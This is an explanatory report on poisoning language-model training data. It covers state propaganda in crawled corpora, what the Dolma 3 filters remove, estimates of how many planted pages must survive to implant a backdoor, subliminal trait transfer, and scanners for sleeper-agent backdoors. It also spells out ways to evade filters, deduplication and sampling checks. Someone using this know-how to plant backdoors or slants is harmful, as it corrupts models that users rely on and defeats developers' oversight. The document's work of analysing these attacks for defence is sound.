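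Common Crawl's archive holds empty pages for Glassbridge's news articles, because the articles load only when a browser runs a program on the page, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such programs. The design was probably an accident, but it meant developers didn't have to filter the material out themselves.

### Chinese state media in the training text

The Chinese case has much better evidence. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies to trace state text from open datasets to the answers of commercial chatbots. It starts with about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

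For the first study, they looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl that its creators had already cleaned and cleared of duplicates. They compared documents by their five-word sequences:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i appears in each document. If two articles each contain 500 different sequences and share 100 of them, their similarity is 100/500, or 0.2. Waight and colleagues counted a similarity of 0.2 or higher as a match, because at that level human readers generally suspected copying.

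Over 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated text. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, so the often-quoted 24% is the highest value. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. State-coordinated text was about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, which made up only 0.04% of the collection. That ratio overstates the difference because the researchers identified state text by its wording but Wikipedia pages by their web addresses. When they also searched for wording copied from Wikipedia, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

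Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were on other pages that had picked up the wording, so blocking official addresses would miss most of these documents. Searching by address also finds much less state text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media websites in FineWeb-2, another dataset based on Common Crawl, and found that they supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages and 1.0% of the Russian ones. The share was far higher in some smaller languages, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur.

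Li and colleagues also found that state-controlled outlets make up a growing share of the state and public media pages in English crawls because independent outlets are leaving. The controlled outlets' share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, climbing sharply from late 2024 as independent broadcasters blocked crawlers. The 93% includes American outlets such as Voice of America, which the database behind the study reclassified as controlled in 2025. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%. All these media together still made up only 0.19% of English pages, but the trend means a government can increase its outlets' share simply by keeping their articles free while others charge or opt out.

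Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so in the second study Waight and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for memorised text. They picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words of each and compared its ending with the real one. An ending counted as memorised if turning it into the real one meant changing less than about 40% of it. By this standard the models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the open CulturaX dataset. The standard is loose, but the researchers applied it to both sets of phrases and checked it by hand. State text therefore probably passed the filters of at least two leading American developers.

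### What the text does to answers

The third study tested whether training on state-controlled news causes a model to answer more favourably to the Chinese government. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on one of three Chinese collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary web pages from CulturaX. They then trained each resulting model to follow instructions in English and asked it 144 political questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

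After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if its tone had not changed. The other two collections also pushed answers in the government's favour, but less strongly. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democratic country. The shift was greatest in Chinese, and it was greater in Japanese, whose writing shares many characters with Chinese, than in less related languages.

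The experiment probably overstates what the same articles would do in normal pretraining. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, so there was little other text to offset the articles, and the articles came at the end of pretraining, when text has more influence than it does earlier. Waight and colleagues acknowledge the timing problem and present the result as a plausible mechanism. They got the same result with Llama 3.1. The slant survived instruction training, but that training was lighter than what a commercial model goes through.

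If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should be friendlier to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers to 70 questions about China, with one answer in each pair translated so that they couldn't tell which one came from the Chinese prompt. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, against 52.8% for questions about other subjects. When an AI model judged the answers, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, both higher than for their smaller counterparts. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

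A gap between languages can have other causes. Chinese-language writing may be friendlier to China even without state involvement, and censorship removes critical text without adding propaganda. A developer can also change a model's answers directly. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions, in English as well as Chinese. Text from public crawls alone would hardly explain that result.

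Yandex's Russian chatbot, Alice, is an even clearer example of direct control. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* reports that in an audit by the Ukrainian analyst Ihor Samokhodsky, Alice first wrote an accurate answer about the Bucha massacre and then replaced it with a refusal. The model evidently had the facts, and another part of the product suppressed them. The audit asked only seven questions per language. In Russian, Alice backed Kremlin narratives in six answers (86%) and DeepSeek-V3 did so in two (29%).

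The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Across 4,941 prompts, the less free a country's press was, the more favourable models tended to be to its government in its own language relative to English. The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, and it did not appear for questions about the United States or China in the same languages. This is a correlation, and the researchers say none of the six studies is decisive alone, so the argument depends on how well they fit together.

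The commercial models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this field. Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the second, fourth and sixth studies on the newest models available when the paper came out in May 2026, and their companion website lets readers compare models. The replication makes it less likely that the pattern was specific to models of GPT-3.5's generation. It did not include the pretraining experiment, so the causal evidence still comes from two older Llama models.

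### Influence on answers and damage to a project

The Chinese text meets the first two conditions for sabotage about as well as anything observed so far. Crawls collected it, it remained after CulturaX's cleaning, commercial models seem to have memorised parts of it, and the finished chatbots lean the way one would expect after training on it. It entered the training data over many years, through enormous volume and constant copying by other sites. The Pravda network has had a fraction of that time, and the evidence shows only that its text reached the crawl archive.

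The third condition is effect, and the Chinese case would give a saboteur very little of it. If an American company's model describes the National People's Congress too kindly when asked in Chinese, it can still write software, solve equations and help build its successor. The company may face criticism and spend some money on corrections, but it loses no time. None of the six studies measured whether state text made a model worse at anything else, and nothing in their results suggests that it did.

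Propaganda also differs from sabotage because it works best through a capable chatbot that millions of people trust. A government that has its views in ChatGPT gains when ChatGPT improves, whereas sabotage succeeds only if the model gets worse or arrives late. Slanted answers could still harm a country, for example if its officials relied on them to judge a rival's intentions, but they would harm the government and not the AI project.

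The way political text entered these models would not easily work for damaging their technical abilities. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, uses consistent phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mostly in one country. Beijing controls much of what people write in Chinese about its leaders, but no government has similar control over writing about calculus or Python, which people publish all over the world.

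A state that spreads propaganda also has little reason to keep it out of its own country's models. If Chinese models learn from Chinese state media, the state gets what it wants at home as well as abroad. China's government worries about foreign text in its models' training data, not its own. Containment would matter for text that made models worse at mathematics, because Chinese developers who use the same public crawls would collect it too.

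Intent is easier to judge in the Chinese case. Officials wrote the scripts for newspapers in China, and the app teaches Chinese users. The newest collection in CulturaX dates from January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, so hardly any of the matching text can have been an attempt to influence chatbots. Waight and colleagues call the influence so far "indirect and unintentional" but warn that governments now have a reason to pursue it deliberately.

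Other Chinese state text does have a foreign audience. Li and colleagues found 2.35 million pages from Chinese state outlets and 8.26 million from Russian state outlets in English crawls. When they had models retrieve state media while answering questions about territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media was retrieved, most strongly with English-language articles. This experiment also tested retrieval rather than training, and the outlets may only have wanted to persuade foreign readers. State media in a training set is therefore weak evidence of an attack, since most of it would be there even if no government had ever thought about AI.

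## What filtering removes from a public training pipeline

State-scripted Chinese news got through the cleaning of one open dataset, so filtering doesn't keep out everything a government writes. Commercial developers rarely describe their filters in enough detail for outsiders to tell how much they keep out. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes far more. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open models, gives the number of documents left after almost every step in making Dolma 3, the collection that Graf and colleagues examined.

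### From 252.6 billion documents to 3.15 billion

The builders extracted the text of 252.6 billion documents from 104 releases of Common Crawl, dating from mid-2013 to late 2024. A blocklist of words in web addresses, aimed at spam and adult content, removed less than 1% of the documents. The builders did not pick out trustworthy websites either, so almost all the selection came later and depended on the text itself.

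The table shows what happens to the documents at each step of the pipeline. The builders designed these steps to remove junk rather than poison, so the right-hand columns describe how each step could accidentally protect against poison.

| Step | Share of the crawl left | Poison it could remove | Poison it was never meant to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of web addresses | 99% | Pages at addresses that look like spam | Pages anywhere else |
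| Length limits | 59% | Scraps of text and enormous pages | Articles of ordinary length |
| Limits on symbols | 37% | Random characters | Fluent text |
| Limits on repetition within a page | 24% | Pages that repeat one message endlessly | Text with normal variety |
| Removal of boilerplate and number-heavy lines | 21% | Very little | Almost everything |
| English test | 19% | Poison in other languages | Poison in English |
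| Rules about odd sentences | 15% | Garbled or shouted text | Normal sentences |
| Removal of exact copies | 5.1% | All but one copy of a text | The remaining copy |
| Removal of near-copies | 3.9% | Many lightly edited copies | Separately written texts with the same message |
| Removal of repeated passages | 3.8% | Stock paragraphs pasted into many pages | Passages that occur once |
| Choice by topic and quality | 1.25% | Badly written text | Well-written falsehoods |

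How much a filtering step removes depends on when it runs. The Dolma builders ran their English test late because it is slow, and by then their other rules had probably discarded most of the pages in other languages, so the test removed only 2.4% of the crawl. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that a similar test removed 71.8% of the tokens when run alone on unfiltered text from DCLM, another open collection.

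All the steps down to the rules about odd sentences cost the builders about $11,300 in rented computing, or 4.5 cents per million documents. A simple program can count symbols and repeated phrases at that price, but nothing that cheap can tell whether a page about vaccines is true.

Removing duplicates affects a propaganda network more than any rule about wording. The builders first deleted exact copies, which cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. They then grouped pages that shared most of their short word sequences and kept only the most recently crawled page from each group, whether or not it was the authentic version. A story that the Pravda network copied word for word to 150 sites would shrink to a single document. Near-copies are a little more likely to survive, because the builders split the collection into 32 parts and compared pages only within each part.

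In the last step, the builders sorted the remaining 9.7 billion documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality levels, making 480 groups. A small classifier, trained to tell helpful answers and conversations from ordinary web text, had scored each document. The builders then decided how much to take from each group. In one example in *Olmo 3*, they drop the bottom 40% of a topic and use the top 5% seven times. They also raised the share of science and software pages, because small test models did better when trained on more of them. In all, training used 3.15 billion different web documents.

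The score measures how a text is written, so a polished false article could rank above a clumsy true one and appear in training more than once. Other developers also screen for content. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which covers a model trained mainly on English and Chinese text, describes a blocklist of known malicious sites and a classifier that finds material prohibited by policy. Chinese rules require some filtering of this kind, as the next section explains. Neither the blocklist nor the classifier would catch a factual error, such as a wrong melting point for tin.

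### How many pages someone would have to plant

The figure of 250 documents comes from an experiment that put the poison straight into the training data. *Olmo 3*'s counts make it possible to estimate how many pages an outsider would have to publish for that many to arrive. If a share s of the planted documents survives, the number to plant is

n = 250 / s

Getting 250 poisoned documents through filtering takes 2,500 documents if 10% survive and 25,000 if 1% survive. At the whole Dolma 3 pipeline's survival rate of 1.25% (3.15/252.6), it takes 20,000.

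That rate understates how often a page with original text survives filtering. Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly, so the 252.6 billion documents include many copies of the same text, and deleting the extra copies does not hinder a saboteur. A text without copies only has to pass the rules, as 15.3% of documents did, and then the final selection, as 32.6% did. Its chance of passing both is about 5%, which lowers n to 5,000.

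Survival rates differ in other pipelines. In tests by Mohri and colleagues, DCLM's full filtering left 2.1% of the tokens. If documents survived at the same rate, an attacker would have to plant about 11,900 of them. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first model, reports that 0.94 trillion of 4.83 trillion words survived, or 19%. That count starts after the removal of other languages, so it overstates the survival rate. At 19%, about 1,300 German documents would be enough.

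These estimates all assume that the crawler collects every planted page. If it reaches only half of them, the saboteur needs twice as many. They also assume that each surviving document still contains the text the attack depends on, although the pipeline cuts lines and passages from documents it keeps. Planting 250/s pages puts 250 into the training set only on average, so if each page survived independently, the saboteur would have only about an even chance of getting at least that many through. But pages built from one template on one site are likely to pass or fail together, so a single rule could remove nearly all of them or none.

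A careful adversary's pages may pass the filters much more often than the average page. The limits on length and symbols alone removed 62.5% of the crawl, but most of what they removed was there by accident, such as near-empty pages and lists of product codes. An adversary who writes normal articles avoids those losses. The adversary can also study an open pipeline's public filters, though a commercial laboratory's private filters may treat the same text differently.

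Filtering would probably remove the poison in the 250-document experiment at a higher rate than average, because a quality classifier should rank its random word fragments near the bottom. Fluent false articles are more likely to pass the filters, but they compete with the true text on their subject, so an attack needs far more than 250 of them to get through. These filters are therefore most useful against the kind of poison that needs the fewest documents.

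A backdoor taught through fluent text might avoid both problems but could require many more documents. Hu and colleagues' strongest agent backdoors took about half a million poisoned documents. An attacker would have to publish 10 million pages at a survival rate of 5%, or 40 million at 1.25%, which is about 2% of a monthly Common Crawl release. At its busiest, the Pravda network published more than 20,000 articles a day. A state could publish enough pages to plant a simple backdoor, although most of the Pravda network's output would be wasted because the network copies so much.

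None of the steps in the table limits how much text one website can contribute. With a cap of 100 documents per site, a saboteur would need at least 200 sites to plant 20,000 documents, which is somewhat more sites than the Pravda network has. The cap would hinder a lone attacker much more than a government. It would also discard most of the text from large, reliable sites unless the developer exempted them, and exempted sites that accept outside contributions would still be vulnerable to poisoning.

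### Pressure to filter less

Developers might relax their filters for reasons unrelated to security. Mohri and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of DCLM's unfiltered text and on filtered versions of the same samples. Most of the filters improved the smallest model. With a sample of 670 million tokens, models of at least 330 million parameters made better predictions after training on the unfiltered text, as long as they went over it enough times. The filters had removed junk but also useful text that the larger models could learn from.

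The researchers then deliberately added pages with their words in random order. At first these pages made the 330-million-parameter model worse, but after about 11 billion tokens of training it had overtaken the model trained without them. Only the largest amount, eight times as much shuffled text as original text, had not improved the model by the end of the experiment.

Mohri and colleagues predict that for DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ computing operations. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is

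6 × parameters × training tokens

Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 10²⁴ operations. The predicted point is about a million times that amount, so no developer will soon have that reason to stop filtering altogether. Looser filters could become worthwhile much earlier, though, and each relaxation raises s. With no filter, s is 1, and the 250 documents only have to be collected.

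Like Ru and colleagues' noise, this junk was meaningless or scrambled, so the results don't show that large models can be trained on false statements without harm. The paper acknowledges that someone could make harmful text, such as false statements that look just like good data, and reports finding no large amounts of it in Common Crawl. That is reassuring about accidental pollution, but a government could still add such text deliberately.

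### Less web text, or web text at one remove

Developers can also reduce their exposure by training on material other than crawled web pages. Olmo 3's developers did this only to a limited extent in pretraining, where 76% of the tokens were ordinary web pages and another 2.6% were mathematical pages from Common Crawl. Most of the rest came from scientific papers and code on GitHub. Outsiders can add to these sources too, though poisoning them takes a different kind of effort.

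Training data bought from commercial providers can still be poisoned, because the pages come from the web. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of 245 billion raw pages from commercial providers and a selected part of Common Crawl. The developer separated mathematics, code and science pages early on and gave them their own filters, since standard filters can discard useful technical text. An outsider can't easily tell which pages the providers collected or which filter a page will go through, so poison is harder to aim.

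Synthetic data, or text written by AI models, plays a bigger part in a later stage that the Olmo team calls midtraining. This stage used 100 billion tokens, about 57.5% of them synthetic and 27.5% from web pages. Much of the synthetic text started as something a person posted online. The team had an OpenAI model turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, and it used other models to rewrite mathematical web pages and code from GitHub. Such rewriting would probably remove a strange trigger phrase, but a false claim could survive and even gain authority if it became the marked answer to a question.

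Using less web text also protects less against a backdoor than against a general slant, because a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents in the training data. A developer that replaces a random half of its web pages with other material halves the expected number of poisoned documents, but a saboteur can offset this by planting twice as many. Keeping only sites that the developer has checked protects much more.

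*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch collection whose web pages come only from sites with a permissive licence in the header or footer, and people checked every site's licence by hand. The project adopted these strict rules because automatic detection makes mistakes, such as taking the licence for a site's icons as a licence for its articles. The manual check also means that someone has at least looked at each site. But a licence shows only that the developer may use the text, and a dishonest publisher can easily grant one. Content hashes wouldn't identify a dishonest publisher either, because they show only whether a page has changed.

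Reinforcement learning needs little web text, although developers may take some practice tasks from public sources. After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors. Even so, pretraining took over 90% of the computing used to develop the model. Reinforcement learning also doesn't reliably remove the effects of earlier training, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived it.

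### Traits that pass through harmless-looking text

A developer that generates its own training text knows where the text came from, but the text may still pass on unwanted traits of the model that wrote it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes one result from the 2025 work, in which training a model on strings of random numbers gave it a liking for owls. A filter that searched for mentions of owls would have found nothing to remove.

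In that form, the effect hardly crossed between model families. When Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen, a Chinese model, on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the trait almost disappeared. A change that makes one model produce slightly different numbers probably corresponds to the same trait in another only if both models started from the same parameters. This limits the danger from a rival's model but not from a developer's own models, which developers often use to write training data for the next ones.

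Draganov and colleagues produced a similar effect across model families. They told one model to have a hidden preference for a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary questions, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers acquired the preference too. In nearly every combination of models and subjects, they named the subject, or something close to it, as a favourite much more often than models trained on clean answers did.

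The researchers then tested whether a developer could remove the poison before training. They gave some filters no information about the attack and gave others information that a real developer would not have, including a full description of the method and the target. The table compares how many poisoned samples three of the filters caught.

| Filter | Other kinds of poison caught | False alarms on clean samples | Hidden-liking samples caught |
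|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word frequencies | 100% | 3.6% | 4.1–5.1% |
| AI judge without knowledge of the attack | 100% | 7.8% | 0.1–1.2% |
| AI judge with a full description of the attack | 100% | 0–0.07% | 1.4–5.8% |

The other poison was a conventional backdoor with a visible trigger word for the first two filters, and four subtler kinds, each described in advance, for the informed judge. The filters therefore work well against poison that leaves a recognisable sign. Against the hidden liking, the first two flagged poisoned samples about as often as clean ones, or less often, so their warnings carried almost no information.

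Training on the filtered data confirmed this. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50% of answers after the researchers removed a random tenth of the samples. The figure was 56% after the informed judge filtered the data and 44% after another model reworded every answer. Rewording worked better for Stalin, cutting the rate from 33% to 8%. None of the 11 defences consistently stopped the attack. Even a classifier trained on real poisoned samples stopped it for only one of the four subjects.

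These results apply more to a compromised supplier of fine-tuning data than to web pages. In the main tests, every sample in the dataset was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean samples, success depended on the proportion that was poisoned. For example, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This is the opposite of the finding for backdoors, and it makes the method far less suitable for someone who controls only a tiny part of a huge web crawl. They also did not test whether the method could make a model worse at programming, which would matter more to a rival's project than the model's opinion of Stalin.

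An AI judge read the finished models' answers to direct questions. It found something wrong in every test of a model with a hidden preference that needed no trigger, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questions caught the preference much less often when it appeared only after a trigger. An automated auditing tool could barely tell either kind of poisoned model from a clean one.

### Scanning the finished model for a backdoor

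Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scan that examines a model's internal workings and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. When the scanner prompts such a model with the formatting markers that normally frame a chat, the model often reproduces fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

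The scanner then tests phrases from the fragments. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable because the model switches to the planted response. Part of a trigger is often enough to cause this, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. It returns a ranked list of suspected triggers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the detection rates. The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response, or 87.8%, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small number. If f is the true rate of false alarms, the chance of seeing none is

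(1 − f)¹³

The test result would still have a 5% chance of occurring if the scanner raised false alarms on about 21% of clean models, so the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in five. The scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, an output that varies from case to case.

The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, using several kinds of fine-tuning. Poison from the web would enter much earlier in training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the backdoor that switched a model to German rarely responded to phrases that merely resembled its trigger. The scanner uses such responses as one of its clues, so it could have less evidence of a backdoor that precise. Later training might also make the poisoned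 examples harder to extract. A developer can run the scan on its own models, but an outside customer with only online access can't, because the scanner needs the model's files.

Another method can give useful warnings without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model in a replication of the "sleeper agents" experiment. Its top results were words close in meaning to the trigger, such as "deploy". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would know from them where to look.

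Once somebody knows the trigger, the backdoor is much easier to study. For *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, a French research institute, planted triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, they found features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected a trigger did not always control the response, and the researchers had to switch off other features, further along, to suppress it.

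A developer can also monitor a model for signs that a backdoor is activating. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple detector, reading the internal activity of sleeper-agent models, ranked a case of imminent misbehaviour above a harmless case more than 99% of the time. Some versions of the detector were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger. The paper also reports that a specialised form of adversarial training on a model's internal activity made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger. Neither method guarantees a clean model, and both target a hidden switch in behaviour, so they do little against a false belief that the model repeats to everyone who asks.

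## China's data rules, domestic sources and warnings of foreign poisoning

The Allen Institute chose its own filters for Dolma 3, whereas the Chinese government tells developers what to look for in their training data. China's security service has also publicly warned that hostile foreigners may try to poison that data. Chinese developers can draw on big domestic platforms and state collections, so China should be the country best placed to protect its models by controlling where their data comes from, if any country can.

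### What the Ministry of State Security has alleged

The Ministry of State Security oversees China's intelligence services and secret police. On 5 August 2025 it published a warning on the messaging service WeChat about AI training data. The ministry complained mainly about the quality of the data, according to *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025). It said that AI data often contains false information, invented stories and biased opinions, and that false text written by AI ends up in the training data of later models. It listed manipulated markets, public panic and wrong diagnoses as possible results, and proposed risk assessments, regular data cleaning and stricter supervision of sources.

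Zou's account mentions no foreign operation. Shen Yang, a Tsinghua University professor quoted in it, thought that malicious acts of this kind were usually isolated and not part of a conspiracy. An industry researcher told Science and Technology Daily (2025), an official newspaper, that pollution can be deliberate but can also come from careless collection and checking. In *AI*, a column in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Lan (2025) goes further and counts a developer's failure to remove harmful text as data poisoning. By that definition, almost every large model has been poisoned, whether or not anyone attacked it.

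Zhang Xi, a professor at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, warned in Zou's article of adversaries who plant content contrary to China's "core socialist values". His example was foreign-made models that had produced separatist text about Tibet. But foreign developers train on foreign writing, much of which disagrees with Beijing about Tibet, so their models could produce such text without anyone poisoning the data.

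The ministry's second warning, on 21 April 2026, was sharper. *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* (Wang, 2026) relayed its text for state television. The ministry said that AI poisoning had become a complete underground industry, with separate suppliers for software, content, account registration and mass posting. It said that parts of this industry crossed borders, that poisoning might even involve espionage, and that "hostile forces" abroad might use the same channels to spread political rumours. It named no country, operation or damaged model. The only activity it cited was a commercial trade in faked recommendations, which Chinese television had exposed the month before.

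The April text also describes backdoors set off by a keyword or a type of product, and warns that they are hard to find in routine reviews. However, the routes it lists are fine-tuning, plug-ins and tampering with interfaces, which all require more access than an attacker gets by publishing web pages.

Later statements were no more specific about poisoning. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports on a September 2026 article by the minister, Chen Yixin. Chen accused hostile forces of using generative AI to fabricate rumours and named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

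The lack of a named case doesn't prove that none exists, since an intelligence service may have evidence it won't publish. But the ministry has other reasons to raise the alarm. China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, says the talk of "AI poisoning" follows a long official tradition of describing unwelcome information as contamination. In December 2025 the ministry had warned about models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives". That is a complaint about the models' opinions, and ordinary foreign training text would be enough to produce them. The warnings are therefore poor evidence that a foreign state has tried poisoning, though they are good evidence that China's security service takes the danger seriously.

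### Where the 11.2% comes from

The August warning's most repeated claim is that harmful output rises by 11.2% when 0.01% of the training text is false. The ministry credited this only to "research". *China’s Ministry of Public Security warns of cyber data pollution*, a Global Times report reprinted by the Vientiane Times, also gives a rise of 7.2% when 0.001% is false. The report names the wrong ministry.

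The ministry's source for both figures is almost certainly the New York University medical study. The figures fit the study's vaccine test, in which Kowatek says over 10% and over 7% of answers were wrong at the same two poison rates.

The ministry may have misread it, though. Kowatek's figures include any mistakes that a clean model would also have made, but the ministry presents its figures as increases. The researchers found an increase of only 4.8% at 0.001%.

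More seriously, the warning omitted that the researchers had measured how false vaccine articles affected answers about vaccines. The ministry turned this result into a rule about AI models and false text in general. Zhang's examples in Zou's article are just as hard to use as evidence. He said that 5,000 invented medical records raised misdiagnosis by 73%, and that three altered video frames led self-driving cars to hit pedestrians in 92% of tests, but he named neither study. The second may not have involved training, since someone can also fool a car by altering what its camera sees on the road.

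### What developers have to check

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to use training data from lawful sources. They exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover a model that a laboratory or ministry keeps for its own use, even though a rival might most want to sabotage that kind of model.

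The detailed checks come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) issued in February 2024. Developers use this technical document, which is not a law, for the security assessment they submit before launching a public service. A national standard with the same approach, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November.

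Under the 2024 requirements, a developer must assess each source before collecting from it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is unlawful or harmful. The developer must check again after collecting and discard the source if it exceeds the same limit. How strict this is depends on what the developer treats as one source. A hostile website that would fail on its own could pass as part of a whole crawl, because its pages would barely change the overall percentage.

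The developer must also keep records of where the data came from: the licence for an open dataset, a collection log for its own crawl, and a contract for purchased data. These records don't show whether a page is true, but they would help a developer who discovered a problem find everything else from the same source.

The 2024 document allows foreign data. It says developers who need it should combine it sensibly with domestic data, but it sets no maximum share. It separately excludes information that Chinese cybersecurity law requires to be blocked. A strict reading of that exclusion would bar developers from using Wikipedia, which China has blocked in all languages since 2019, and so would also protect their models from attacks on Wikipedia's snapshots.

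Before launch, people must inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96% of those items must pass. Software that looks for keywords and classifies content must then check a random sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The finished model must also answer test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of its answers must be acceptable.

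The document lists 31 risks to look for, in five groups. The first covers political and criminal content, such as calls to overthrow the state, damage to national unity, terrorism and obscenity. The next three cover discrimination, commercial offences and violations of people's rights. The last covers accuracy in services with special safety needs, such as medical advice.

### Whether the checks would find a backdoor

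These checks suit the kind of foreign influence the ministry mostly describes. If an outsider filled a website with calls for Tibetan independence, the keyword search would probably flag it and the source would exceed the 5% limit. But an attacker can plant a backdoor with documents that break no rule on the list, such as ones that contain an ordinary-looking computer command or an odd phrase followed by gibberish.

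The sample that people read is also far too small to find a rare kind of page. If r is the share of documents that a saboteur has planted, the chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − r)⁴⁰⁰⁰

The table applies this to a training set of one billion documents. The three amounts correspond to the 250-document experiment, the lowest poison rate in the medical study, and the half-million documents that produced the strongest agent backdoors.

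| Planted documents | Share of the set | Chance that the sample contains one | Average number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.000025% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 3.9% | 0.04 |
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 86% | 2 |

Even in the last case, an inspector would have to recognise that two strange pages among 4,000 were hostile. The dataset would still pass even if the inspector recognised them, because a 96% pass rate allows 160 bad pages in a sample of that size. This threshold makes sense for general quality, where a few bad pages do little harm, but it does not protect against a fault that 250 bad pages are enough to cause.

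The software check covers a much larger sample, a tenth of the data, which is enough to include about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. But the software would have to be set up to detect them, and its keyword lists concern politics and crime. Some developers surely run other checks, including the searches for unusual text and duplicates that ordinary data cleaning requires. Those would have a better chance of finding crude poison than anything in the official sampling rules.

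Zhang observes that nobody could inspect by hand the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. At 1,000 tokens a page and one page a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would take more than 120,000 years to read them all.

Examiners who question the finished model would miss most backdoors because they don't know the trigger, but they could find a planted political opinion that shows up without a trigger. The rules may therefore make China's models quite resistant to foreign propaganda while adding very little protection against technical sabotage, the type of poisoning that could delay a Chinese AI project.

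### How much of the data can be Chinese

Chinese developers could avoid many foreign saboteurs by not using foreign pages, but Chinese text is scarce. Zhang puts it at only 1.3% of global datasets for large models and argues that the shortage, together with copyright limits, pushes developers in China towards machine-translated and synthetic text of lower quality.

Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, gave a very different figure in August 2025, saying that Chinese data made up more than 60% of the training data in many domestic models and 80% in some. The two claims can both be true, because Zhang was describing the world's datasets, while a Chinese developer can use a larger share of the existing Chinese text, repeat it, translate other text into Chinese or generate more. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures how much of the 60% was originally written in China.

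Translation can bring the same foreign poison into training data twice. If a developer trains on an English article about concrete and its Chinese translation, a false claim in the article appears in both. Removing duplicates won't catch the second copy, because the usual methods compare words and the two versions share almost none.

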